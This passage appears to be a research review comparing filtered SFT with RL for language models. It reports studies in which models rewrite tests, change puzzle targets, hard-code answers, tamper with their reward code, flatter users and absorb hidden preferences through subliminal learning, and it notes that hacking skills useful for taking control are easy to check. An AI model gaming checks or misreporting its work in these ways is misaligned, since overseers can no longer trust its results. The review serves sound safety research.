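| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

A model can easily lose the ability to solve problem B during RL. Yue and colleagues compared algorithms using eight samples per prompt. With that many samples, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce no correct answer 92% of the time. When this happens on B, RL has no correct answer to reinforce, while training on A changes parameters that B also depends on.

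Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest school maths problems that the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25. They also found that the base models were quite likely to produce the reasoning the RL models wrote. By contrast, distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised a small model's pass@k at every k they tested.

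RRV and colleagues found the same pattern in filtered SFT, which is more relevant to imitation. They applied STaR, a 2022 form of expert iteration, to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that average pass@1 across six maths benchmarks rose from 11.08% to 13.02%, while pass@64 barely changed, from 46.30% to 46.32%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but learned to solve hardly any new ones.

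The same paper suggests this limit may not be fixed. When the model was trained before RL on its own solutions, which used many different strategies, its pass@64 was 2.3 to 6.6 points higher than after RL alone, depending on the benchmark. The model wrote these solutions itself, but it was prompted with human-written descriptions and examples of the strategies. So training a model on its own outputs can widen the range of problems it solves if the developer selects outputs for variety as well as success.

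Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examine which of a model's choices RL changes. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME competition problems on the first attempt before RL and 19.3% afterwards. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the RL model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

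These results suggest that most of the skill was already in the base model, which wrote 96% of the text. But they are also evidence against the idea that RL only makes likely answers more likely. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities brought no gain on AIME. Using the base model's own first choices at the disputed positions gave only 14.7%, so the RL model's choices contributed something that the base model's did not. The RL model also solved 40% of the problems within 16 attempts, and the base model solved 30%. At 256 attempts, however, the hybrid solved 67.5% and the RL model only 61.4%, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

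Other researchers argue that RL discovers new solutions if the tasks are new to the model and training lasts long enough. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus between the two views. On problems the base model already solves, RL mostly makes the model better at selecting among solutions it can already produce, but RL may add abilities at the edge of what the model can do. If a developer gave the model hints from a stronger teacher on problems it never solves alone, RL would have some successes to reinforce. Part of any new ability might then come from the teacher, as in distillation.

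AlphaGo Zero shows that training on a system's own play can create abilities that the system practically lacked at the start. It began as a random network, which would not have played a champion-level game in any feasible number of attempts. But AlphaGo Zero had advantages that the models in Yue and colleagues' study lacked. Search found better moves than the network would have chosen, and the opponent improved along with the player, so the task never became too easy to learn from. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might allow RL to go beyond the base model.

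The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 38,000, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. At 99% per step, a model finishes 37% of its attempts. The second model has no new abilities at the level of single steps, but it can do a task that the first practically can't. This seems the best reason not to be very reassured by pass@k results on short maths problems.

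### Tasks that keep a human ceiling

How closely ability stays tied to the human level depends on what does the checking and how many attempts a developer can afford.

| Task | Check | Ceiling on what selection can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go, chess, formal proofs | Exact rules | Not tied to human ability |
| Programs, maths problems | Tests or known answers | Whatever the tests can distinguish |
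| Essays, advice, summaries | Human opinion | What people can recognize as better |
| Strategy for a company or government | Results years later | High in principle, but very few attempts |

Strategy is the most likely of these abilities to stay near the human level. A developer can't make 16 attempts at running a real government for ten years and keep the best one, so the model has to rely mainly on what people have written about strategy. Averaging across those writers can remove their scattered errors but not the ones most of them share. A good simulation would weaken this limit by making many attempts practical.

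The ceiling for essays and advice is somewhat above the level of human authors, and it holds only while people judge them without much help. Judges who use tools or other models to find errors can recognize improvements they would otherwise miss.

Some abilities that would help a system take control are easy to check. A script can check whether an attempt to break into a test computer succeeded. Persuasion takes longer to measure, but an experimenter who isn't persuasive can still measure it by asking people whether they changed their minds. For these abilities, imitating selected outputs gives little assurance that a model will stay near the human level, even if every training stage is supervised.

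Skills may also carry over from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that are harder to check. RRV and colleagues built their varied solutions from school maths problems alone, but after RL the model also improved at writing code and reasoning about stories. The code and story benchmarks also had answers to check against, and the model was small, so this is only weak evidence that strategic skill would rise similarly.

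## When the success check lets bad behaviour into the training data

An outcome filter removes failed solutions from a training set but keeps any that pass by cheating, so SFT teaches the cheat along with the honest solutions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of compression. A check reduces everything the developer cares about to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

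How much cheating ends up in the training data depends on how often the model cheats, how often honest attempts succeed, and how many outputs the developer keeps for each prompt.

### Hard prompts supply most of the cheats

Suppose a developer has 1,000 easy programming prompts and 1,000 hard ones, and the model writes 64 programs for each prompt. As in the median example, 30% of the programs for the easy prompts pass honestly and 2% pass by gaming the tests. For the hard prompts, only 0.1% pass honestly, but gaming the tests is no harder, so 2% still pass that way.

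| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 30% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Gamed passes | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Gamed share of all passing programs | 6.25% | 95% | 12% |
| Prompts with at least one pass in 64 | nearly 100% | 74% | 87% |
| Gamed share if one pass is kept per prompt | 6.25% | 95% | 44% |

If the developer trains on every passing program, about 12% of the data is gamed, because most passing programs come from the easy prompts. But developers often limit the number of examples per prompt. If the developer keeps only one passing program per prompt, the data includes a program from nearly all the easy prompts and from 743 of the hard ones. About 770 of these 1,743 programs, or 44%, are gamed.

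Drawing more samples makes this worse. With 16 programs per prompt the gamed share would be 26%, and with 256 it would be 51%. Extra attempts add almost nothing on easy prompts, which already have a passing program, while on hard prompts they mostly produce more programs that cheat.

A model that learns to match this data will game the tests on 95% of its attempts at hard prompts, up from 2%. If each output has its own logit, as in the earlier calculations, and RL runs until the model passes 99% of the time, the model will game the tests on about 99% of its attempts at hard prompts and 0.5% at easy ones. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the model games the tests about half the time under either method. Stopping once the model matches the data, as SFT does, keeps cheating rare only on prompts where honest successes are common.

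The example probably makes the filter look more effective than it is, because it assumes that gaming is equally common on both kinds of prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured how often five models cheated at text-based games, and for most models and games the rate rose with difficulty.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a small share of cheating answers in the training data affects real models. The task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, using each number once. The model receives two Python files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and has to return both. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test or changing the target number. An answer counts as cheating if it passes the test without solving the original puzzle. The researchers could compute exactly whether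 an answer solved the original puzzle, and they kept this true score out of training.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 demonstrations, of which 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of those, or fewer than 200, were cheats. Nobody had asked the model to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. Removing the failures cut only about 400 demonstrations, so it barely raised the share of cheats.

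Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the filtered demonstrations for five epochs (passes through the data). They then ran GRPO on new puzzles, rewarding the models for passing the test and for correct formatting.

They also ran RL on eight models without the SFT stage. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles instead, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

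SFT changed this for several of the six models. After SFT alone, their cheating rate was close to zero, but under RL it began to climb within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely token, and on 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated.

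A control run shows that the cheats in the SFT data caused the cheating during RL. When the researchers removed the cheats before SFT and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. They could identify the cheats because they had the true score. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tries to screen for such cheats using a model's gradients.

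In the next experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the dataset at 2,000 demonstrations but replaced honest ones with cheats until cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20%. They trained three small models on each version and then ran RL. All three models started cheating earlier when the data contained more cheats. Llama 3.2-3B ended with a cheating rate of around 80% regardless of the share. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached between 45% and 52%.

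The concentration of cheats seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after training on the full dataset, which contained nearly 200 cheats, but reached 80% after training on a small dataset with only 100. Honest demonstrations may even protect a model. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after RL with no SFT, three times its rate after SFT on data with 5% cheats. These comparisons are only suggestive because the experiments also differ in the amount of training.

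SFT also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only with RL, changed the puzzle. For example, when it could not make 57, it wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with SFT and then RL, almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted any answer.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the researchers let models see some of the tests and hid the rest, then used another model to identify cheats among the solutions that passed the visible tests. After SFT and RL on the puzzles, the share of cheats rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Here the models mostly copied answers from the visible tests. One function that was supposed to add up squares returned 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything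 else.

### What near-zero cheating after SFT means

A model that perfectly imitates data with 1.2% cheats should cheat 1.2% of the time, which looks like zero on most graphs. The models in Countdown-Code may have learned exactly what the data contained, so their low rate of cheating before RL doesn't show that imitation is harmless and RL does the damage. Khalifa and colleagues also report that cheating on HumanEval increased after SFT as well as after RL, although Qwen3-8B was still at only 3% before RL.

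The result does support the claim that imitation keeps rare behaviour rare. RL raised the behaviour from 1.2% to 96.3%, a factor of 80, on puzzles that the model could often solve honestly. A completed round of filtered SFT can multiply a behaviour that much only where about one attempt in 80 passes the filter.

This seems to conflict with the median example, in which RL made a rare cheat even rarer compared with honest solutions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that explains the difference. They divide a model's outputs into correct ones (G), cheats that pass (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the check accepts every correct output. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, and let q be the share of cheats among passing outputs. Under idealized RL in very small steps, q grows exactly when:

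(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because common cheats contribute more to the reward gradient. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if the change that makes correct outputs more likely than rejected ones also makes cheats more likely than correct outputs.

In the median example, with a separate logit for each output, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The cheats' share of the passes therefore grows only if it is already more than half. But a real network uses the same parameters for many prompts, which can help a cheat much more than honest work, because the code that makes a test accept everything is the same for every puzzle, while each puzzle needs its own solution.

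Suppose there are 100 prompts like the median example. Each has its own logit for the honest solution, but one shared logit controls the cheat on all of them. All 100 prompts then push up the cheat's logit, while only one pushes up each honest logit. Even though honest passes are 15 times as common, the cheat's logit rises 100/15, or about 6.7, times as fast. The condition becomes q > 1/101, so the cheat becomes more likely relative to the honest solutions once cheats make up about 1% of passes.

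SFT on the filtered data also raises the shared logit faster at first. But once the model cheats on more than 6.25% of attempts, the honest examples in the dataset push the cheat's probability back down. RL has no such fixed examples, and each new cheat that passes the check adds to the next update. The calculation exaggerates the contrast, since models reuse honest skills across prompts too, but it shows why a fixed dataset can limit cheating when RL doesn't.

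Moya and colleagues show the same contrast in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model has to replace a string of digits according to a rule, but the check covers only the last two digits. Each prompt includes a hint that gets those two right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint passes. The researchers first trained the model with SFT on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% cheats and 40% rejected outputs. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs, but only 2.2% were correct.

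The share of passing outputs that are cheats at the start of training also matters here. In simpler simulations, correctness fell throughout training when that share was 50%, rose for a while and then fell when it was 30%, and kept rising when it was 10%. So how often a model cheats after SFT can determine whether the RL that follows makes it better or worse at the real task.

A developer can't tell from the success check whether it is letting bad behaviour into the training data. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, including every output and verdict, would be the same whether the passing outputs were correct or not. The same reasoning applies to a filtered SFT dataset. The developer needs other information about correctness, for example from reading a sample of the outputs.

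### Habits that surface later

Like *Countdown-Code*, *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that imitation made a model more likely to cheat under later RL. The model answered science questions, and a judge model scored its answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. The SFT data were answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy the rubric. Then, during RL, the student increasingly claimed to meet the criteria without supplying the content.

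By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the student's answers. When the researchers had the judge regrade the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the student's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For a student that began with on-policy distillation instead of SFT, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both students learned from a teacher before RL, so having a teacher did not by itself cause the problem.

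A dataset collected early can also miss an exploit that the model hasn't yet mastered. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes RL on programming problems from the website LeetCode, in a set-up where the model can rewrite the tests. For about the first ten steps, the model often tried this and usually failed, because its own program didn't pass the tests it had written. It then went back to honest attempts, but after about step 25 it began rewriting the tests successfully.

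An outcome filter applied in the first ten steps would have removed most of those attempts because they failed, and SFT on the remaining samples would have taught mainly honest solutions. Data collected after step 25 would have contained the working exploit. The early dataset is safer in this case because it was collected before the exploit worked, and a developer loses that protection by sampling again later.

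### Expert iteration on tasks that reward cheating

The best-known earlier experiment on this subject, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), trained models on a series of tasks in which a model could earn reward by misbehaving, starting with flattery. It used both expert iteration and conventional RL, and found that training on the milder tasks could lead a model to edit its own reward function, which it had never been trained to do.

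McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the expert-iteration version with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The model trained on four tasks in turn:

1. Agree with a user's philosophical views.
2. Give a high rating to a user's bad poems.
3. Claim that a checklist is complete when it isn't, despite a note that the user will check.
4. Do the same without the note.

Each task got one round, and the filter kept the outputs whose reward reached a threshold. A fifth task, used only for testing, gave the model a chance to rewrite the code that computed its reward.

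With ordinary sampling, the model never tampered with its reward. The researchers stopped two of the three runs at the third task because the model produced fewer than ten successful cheats on it. The model cheated too rarely for expert iteration to reinforce the behaviour.

The researchers then changed how they collected the data. If an attempt earned too little reward, they showed the model its score, asked it to reflect on how to do better and let it try again, for up to five attempts in total. Only the successful attempt went into the SFT data. In two of three runs, the model trained this way did tamper with its reward in testing, though very rarely. It did so on a single attempt, without reflection.

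A filter can keep only what the model writes, which gives some protection against cheating, but reflection weakens that protection. On the fourth task, gpt-4o-mini never cheated successfully in 10,240 single attempts, but it did in 2% of the sequences with reflection. Other models cheated in up to 97% of sequences. Once such a cheat is in the dataset, SFT teaches the model to produce it on the first try. There are still limits on how far one round of selection can move a model, but they are relative to the model with reflection, which may already cheat far more often than the model alone.

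These experiments exaggerate the risk in one respect. Only cheating could reach the threshold, so every training example was a cheat, whereas cheats are usually a small minority of real data. The experiments were also small, using one model and at most a few hundred examples per task. However, McKee-Reid and colleagues note that Denison and colleagues got similar results from a version of the curriculum that corrects some of these problems.

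### Comparing the two methods under the same check

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to train one copy of a model with filtered SFT and another with RL, use the same flawed check for both, and count how often each one cheats. Khalifa and colleagues compare RL with and without a contaminated SFT stage, but none of their runs keeps training a model on its own filtered outputs instead of switching to RL. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a different comparison, using sibling models to study how exploits are associated with RL post-training.

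Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran filtered SFT and GRPO on the same prompts with the same check, but the check was exact, so there were no cheats to count. Each problem's answer is a single whole number, such as how many integers in a range remain after several filtering steps. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems of mixed difficulty and gave each method 19,200 sampled answers. He tried nine settings for filtered SFT and one for GRPO, so that poor tuning of SFT couldn't explain a win for RL.

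GRPO raised accuracy on new problems from 67.3% to 78.8%, and filtered SFT raised it to 69.6%. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, which the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On those problems, GRPO got 58.0% right, the base model got 29.0%, and no version of filtered SFT got more than 29.7%. In a separate test, three rounds of filtered SFT with fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO.

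The difference on hard problems is probably partly due to the data. Chaudhry kept every distinct correct answer, so only 595 of the 7,961 SFT examples came from hard problems, although these made up about a third of the prompts. With a flawed check, this imbalance would have kept out many of the cheats, because cheats make up most of the passes on hard prompts. It also limits what the model can learn about hard problems. Keeping one pass per prompt corrects the imbalance but removes the protection against cheats. In the example of 2,000 prompts, it raised the share of cheats from 12% to 44%.

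## When correct outputs still pass on unwanted traits

Even if a perfect outcome filter kept every cheat out of the training data, the correct answers could still carry traces of how the model that wrote them reasons and what it prefers. Experiments since 2025 have found that a student model can pick up these traits even when every answer it trains on is correct.

### Honest answers written under a bad prompt

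In 2025, a group of AI safety researchers tried to train a model to cheat using data that contained no cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers, but one test would expect 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, and the only way to pass is to treat those inputs as a special case.

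The experiment had four steps:

1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and said that it would get no reward otherwise. It cheated on 28% of attempts.
2. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, had another model screen out the remaining cheats, and checked the results by hand. They caught two or three cheats that the screening had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
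3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original, although its training data contained no cheats. When the researchers instead left the system prompt in place during fine-tuning, the model cheated less than before.

The reasoning that came before the programs probably explains this. Half of the 146 solutions had reasoning that mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a comment that one was wrong. In the smallest-number example, the reasoning identified the mistake and considered a workaround, but the final program didn't use it.

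Deleting the cheats leaves most of the reasoning about the tests in place. Suppose that under the bad prompt the model thinks about the tests on 60% of problems, and that it cheats on 40% of those and on 10% of the rest. It then cheats on 28% of problems overall, as in the experiment. After the filter deletes the cheats, half of the remaining solutions still contain thoughts about the tests. Suppose also that without the prompt the model thinks about the tests on only 10% of problems, so it cheats on 13%. If training on the filtered solutions teaches it to think about the tests half the time, and it acts on those thoughts as often as before, it will cheat on 25% of problems without the prompt.

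A student that matched the data exactly would never cheat, because in the data all reasoning about the tests is followed by an honest program. The rise in cheating therefore depends on the student learning to reason about the tests faster than it learns to write honest programs anyway, which is plausible with only 146 examples. One reader of the results predicted that much longer training would bring the cheating rate back down, possibly below where it started.

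Fine-tuning on the honest solutions also changed how often other OpenAI models cheated. GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more after fine-tuning without the system prompt than after fine-tuning with it.

### How surprising is this result?

Several readers thought the result was less surprising than it looked. Developers already fine-tune models on outputs written under a helpful prompt so that the models behave the same way without it, and these readers expected a bad prompt to work similarly. The only surprise for them was that the effect survives the filter. The researchers largely agreed about the direction of the effect but were surprised that it could outweigh answers that were honest 100% of the time.

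Another suggestion was that the filter selects for a cheating attitude. On a problem where cheating is difficult, the model may get no further than talking about the tests, and the filter keeps such solutions. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem they could often find an honest solution even where cheating was common. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since the honest solutions to those problems may also contain more thoughts about cheating.

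One of the researchers also thought the result supported the view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so it matters why a model acted well, not only that it did. Critics answered that alignment researchers had long worried about models that do well in training for the wrong reasons. A more technical objection was that training makes the target text more likely through whatever parameter change is easiest, which may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text. This objection matters less when the model writes out its reasoning, because the target text then includes that reasoning.

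The most informative experiment not yet run is to fine-tune on the programs alone. Some readers expected the effect to mostly vanish. If it does, an honest program would be harmless once a developer has removed the reasoning around it. The researchers think dropping a prompt this way is almost certainly not why current commercial models cheat. They tested only this kind of problem, including a multiple-choice version in which cheats were unmistakable.

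### Preferences in lists of numbers

A student model can pick up traits from data that has no visible connection to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In a typical experiment, they tell a model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete any output that isn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When they ask the copy for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than before. They also reported the effect when the data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the traits were harmful tendencies.

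An outcome filter can do very little here because any list in the right format is a correct answer. Reading the lists doesn't help either. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used a simple classifier to try to distinguish a panda-loving model's lists from a neutral model's. Given one list from each, it would pick the panda-loving model's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

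The effect seems to require the teacher and the student to start from the same model. To see why, suppose a model writes correct median functions, half with Python's sort function and half with a loop. By accident, one of its parameters affects both this choice and how often the model names owls as its favourite animal. Training the model to name owls more often raises this parameter, which also makes it use sort in 60% of its functions. A copy of the original model trained on those functions can learn to use sort 60% of the time by raising the same parameter, and then it will name owls more often too. In an unrelated model, the choice depends on different parameters, so learning to use sort more often has no particular effect on how often it names owls.

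Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the connections between a model's traits and its outputs are accidental. They could also be meaningful. A model that loves cats, for example, might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful connections but create more accidental ones. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, which is good evidence that accidental connections cause much of the effect. They don't claim that this proves noise is the only cause.

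### The theorem behind subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, imitating a teacher can't move a student away from the teacher's traits. The starting model has parameters θ. The teacher has parameters θ + εd, where d is the direction of the training step that gave it the trait and ε is small. The student starts at θ and takes one small step toward reproducing the teacher's outputs, on any prompts.

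Let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student minimizes the squared difference, its step is proportional to JᵀJd, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's direction is:

d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

So if d was a step toward naming owls more often, the student's step also makes it name owls more often, even if the prompts are only about numbers. The exception is when Jd is zero, meaning the trait doesn't change the teacher's outputs on these prompts. A student that started from different parameters would have a different J, and the overlap could be negative.

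The theorem allows any choice of prompts but assumes that the student imitates the teacher's outputs without selection. We can extend the argument to an outcome filter. Let g(y) be the gradient of log P(y | x) for the starting model. To first order in ε, the average SFT step on the teacher's passing outputs is:

(average of g) + ε × (covariance of g) × d

Both the average and the covariance are taken over the starting model's own passing outputs. The average of g is the gradient of the log success rate, so the student would take that part of the step even with a neutral teacher. The rest of the step comes from the trait, and its overlap with d is ε times the variance of d · g(y) among passing outputs, where the variance can't be negative.

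Even a perfect filter can therefore only weaken the pull toward the teacher's trait, not reverse it, and it does so by reducing the variety among the outputs that pass. If only one output can pass, such as a single number with no working shown, the variance is zero and the trait can't be passed on. But a page of reasoning or a long program can be written correctly in a great many ways, so the trait can still be passed on.

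More variety doesn't always mean a larger effect, though. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that lists of one-digit numbers transmitted more than lists of three-digit numbers for nearly every animal. They had expected the opposite, because the teacher has fewer options with one-digit numbers.

The theorem also covers only a single small step, so it doesn't predict how large the effect is after thousands of steps. It assumes that training gave the teacher its trait, but in most of the experiments the trait comes from a system prompt, which doesn't change the teacher's parameters.

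### Replications and failures

Other groups have reproduced subliminal learning, but they disagree about where it occurs.

| Student model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clear effect in two studies, though not for every animal |
| Gemma 3 4B | Present in two studies, weaker than in Qwen in one of them |
| Gemma 2B | Present |
| Llama 3.1 | Very strong in one study, absent in another |
| Ministral 8B | Almost none |

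Van der Weijden and colleagues fine-tuned each student on 10,000 outputs and compared it with a student trained on a neutral model's outputs. In their most dramatic result, a student trained on number lists from a copy of Qwen that had been told to love Donald Trump named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the neutral student. But Qwen chose elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training that should have made it choose them more often. The training also reduced the share of valid replies about animals from 99% to about half, so part of the change may be general disruption.

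Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank controls how many are added. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

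They also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. In one test, Qwen was trained on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that called Qwen ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, it then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers about its favourite animal. Under its usual prompt, which calls it Qwen, it did so in 0.9%, down from 8.9% before training.

The title of that paper probably claims too much. Cloud and colleagues found strong effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The theorem also doesn't assume LoRA. But the paper shows that a student can often learn the numbers without the trait. A real network has billions of parameters and many ways to match its data, so it needn't use an accidental connection like the one readily available to the student in the median example.

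The disagreement about Llama 3.1 is harder to explain. Hadley and Gultepe got it to name the target animal almost every time, while Nief and colleagues saw no effect. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many number lists and tuned the training settings for each model, which may explain some of the difference.

Africa and Mani planned to include subliminal learning in their study of consistency training but dropped it because fewer than 20% of 25 attempts produced a measurable preference. Their training data consisted of 50 questions about favourite animals, all with the answer "owl", so they tested whether a model learns a stated preference from a few examples. Because subliminal learning passes a preference through unrelated data, their result is weak evidence about whether it occurs.

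Developers may be able to reduce the risk by skipping certain tokens in training. Nief and colleagues report that an earlier study by Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to tokens on which the teacher and an unmodified model would predict differently, and that the effect vanished when training skipped those tokens. A developer who still has the unmodified model can find these tokens by comparing the two models' predictions.

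The requirement of a shared starting point offers limited reassurance, because some developers meet it by design. DeepSeek-AI and the Hy-Embodied developers, for example, fine-tuned an original checkpoint on outputs from its RL-trained version. If RL gave that version an unwanted trait, the fine-tuned model could have picked it up even from correct answers. Nobody has shown that this happened, and if these developers trained all the parameters, the findings on LoRA suggest that the effect would be small. NVIDIA instead trained a model on solutions from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which had a different starting point, so a visible habit of reasoning could carry over but a hidden preference probably couldn't.

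### Entrenching a fault by self-training

A model that trains on its own outputs has the most closely related teacher possible. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied what happens to a fault the model already has. They tested consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to agree with itself across several attempts or versions of a prompt. Each of their 602 runs had three stages:

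1. They fine-tuned a model to give it a fault.
2. The faulty model wrote answers to new prompts, and a consistency method chose, revised or labelled them.
3. They fine-tuned the faulty model on the result and measured the fault again.

Eighty of the runs instead penalized inconsistency directly during training. The faults were reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users' errors), reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, and emergent misalignment (when training on bad advice on a narrow topic makes a model behave badly in general).

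The sycophancy itself came from correct data. The models trained on about 20 problems in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The user was always right, so every confirmation would have passed a perfect correctness check. But agreeing with the user fits these examples as well as working out the answer does, and it is easier to learn. After training, the models accepted wrong answers in 77.6% of tests on average, excluding runs in which the training failed to produce sycophancy.

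### When selection amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani state a proposition about methods that draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score. According to its title, selection amplifies a fault if and only if higher scores go with the fault. The proof has three steps:

1. Drawing more answers raises the expected score of the best one and never lowers it.
2. The chance that the selected answer is faulty depends only on its score.
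3. So if the fault becomes more common, or at least no less common, as the score rises, selection can't make it rarer. If the fault becomes less common as the score rises, selection can't make it more common.

This proves slightly less than the "if and only if" in the title, because it requires the fault rate to only rise or only fall as the score increases. Otherwise, the same score can suppress or amplify the fault, depending on how many answers the developer draws. Suppose low, middle and high scores are equally likely, and the fault appears in 50% of low-scoring answers, 0% of middle-scoring answers and 40% of high-scoring answers. The average fault rate is 30%. Keeping the highest-scoring of two answers lowers it to about 28%, but keeping the highest-scoring of 16 raises it to about 40%.

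The proposition also shows that selection removes cheating from the data if the score is an exact test for cheating. If the score measures something else, such as whether the answer to a sum is right, the effect of selection on sycophancy depends on how sycophancy and the score are related among the model's answers.

### What the runs found

As a baseline, Africa and Mani fine-tuned the faulty models on one unselected answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. They also tested rejection sampling with an outside reward model. The table gives average changes in the fault rate, in percentage points.

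| What the model trained on | Reward hacking | Sycophancy | Runs in which sycophancy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One most-likely answer, unselected | −7.1 | −0.7 | 30% |
| The answer it was most confident in | −2.8 | +4.2 | 12% |
| Answers that agreed across formats | −2.0 | +4.2 | 20% |
| Its own revised draft | −11.6 | +7.8 | 24% |
| One answer with its own score attached | −1.5 | +6.0 | 24% |
| A ranking model's choice from varied answers | −27.7 | −1.7 | 42% |
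| An outside reward model's choice | −6.2 | +1.5 | 10% |

Unselected self-training lowered reward hacking and left sycophancy almost unchanged, while most other methods raised it. Rejection sampling with the reward model reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average increase was small. Results often varied between runs of the same method by more than the average effect.

Africa and Mani suggest that training on typical answers can disrupt reward hacking because it takes many different forms, while sycophancy survives because it follows one simple pattern of praise and agreement. They found that a small and a large model differed about ten times as much in their reward-hacking outputs as in their sycophantic outputs.

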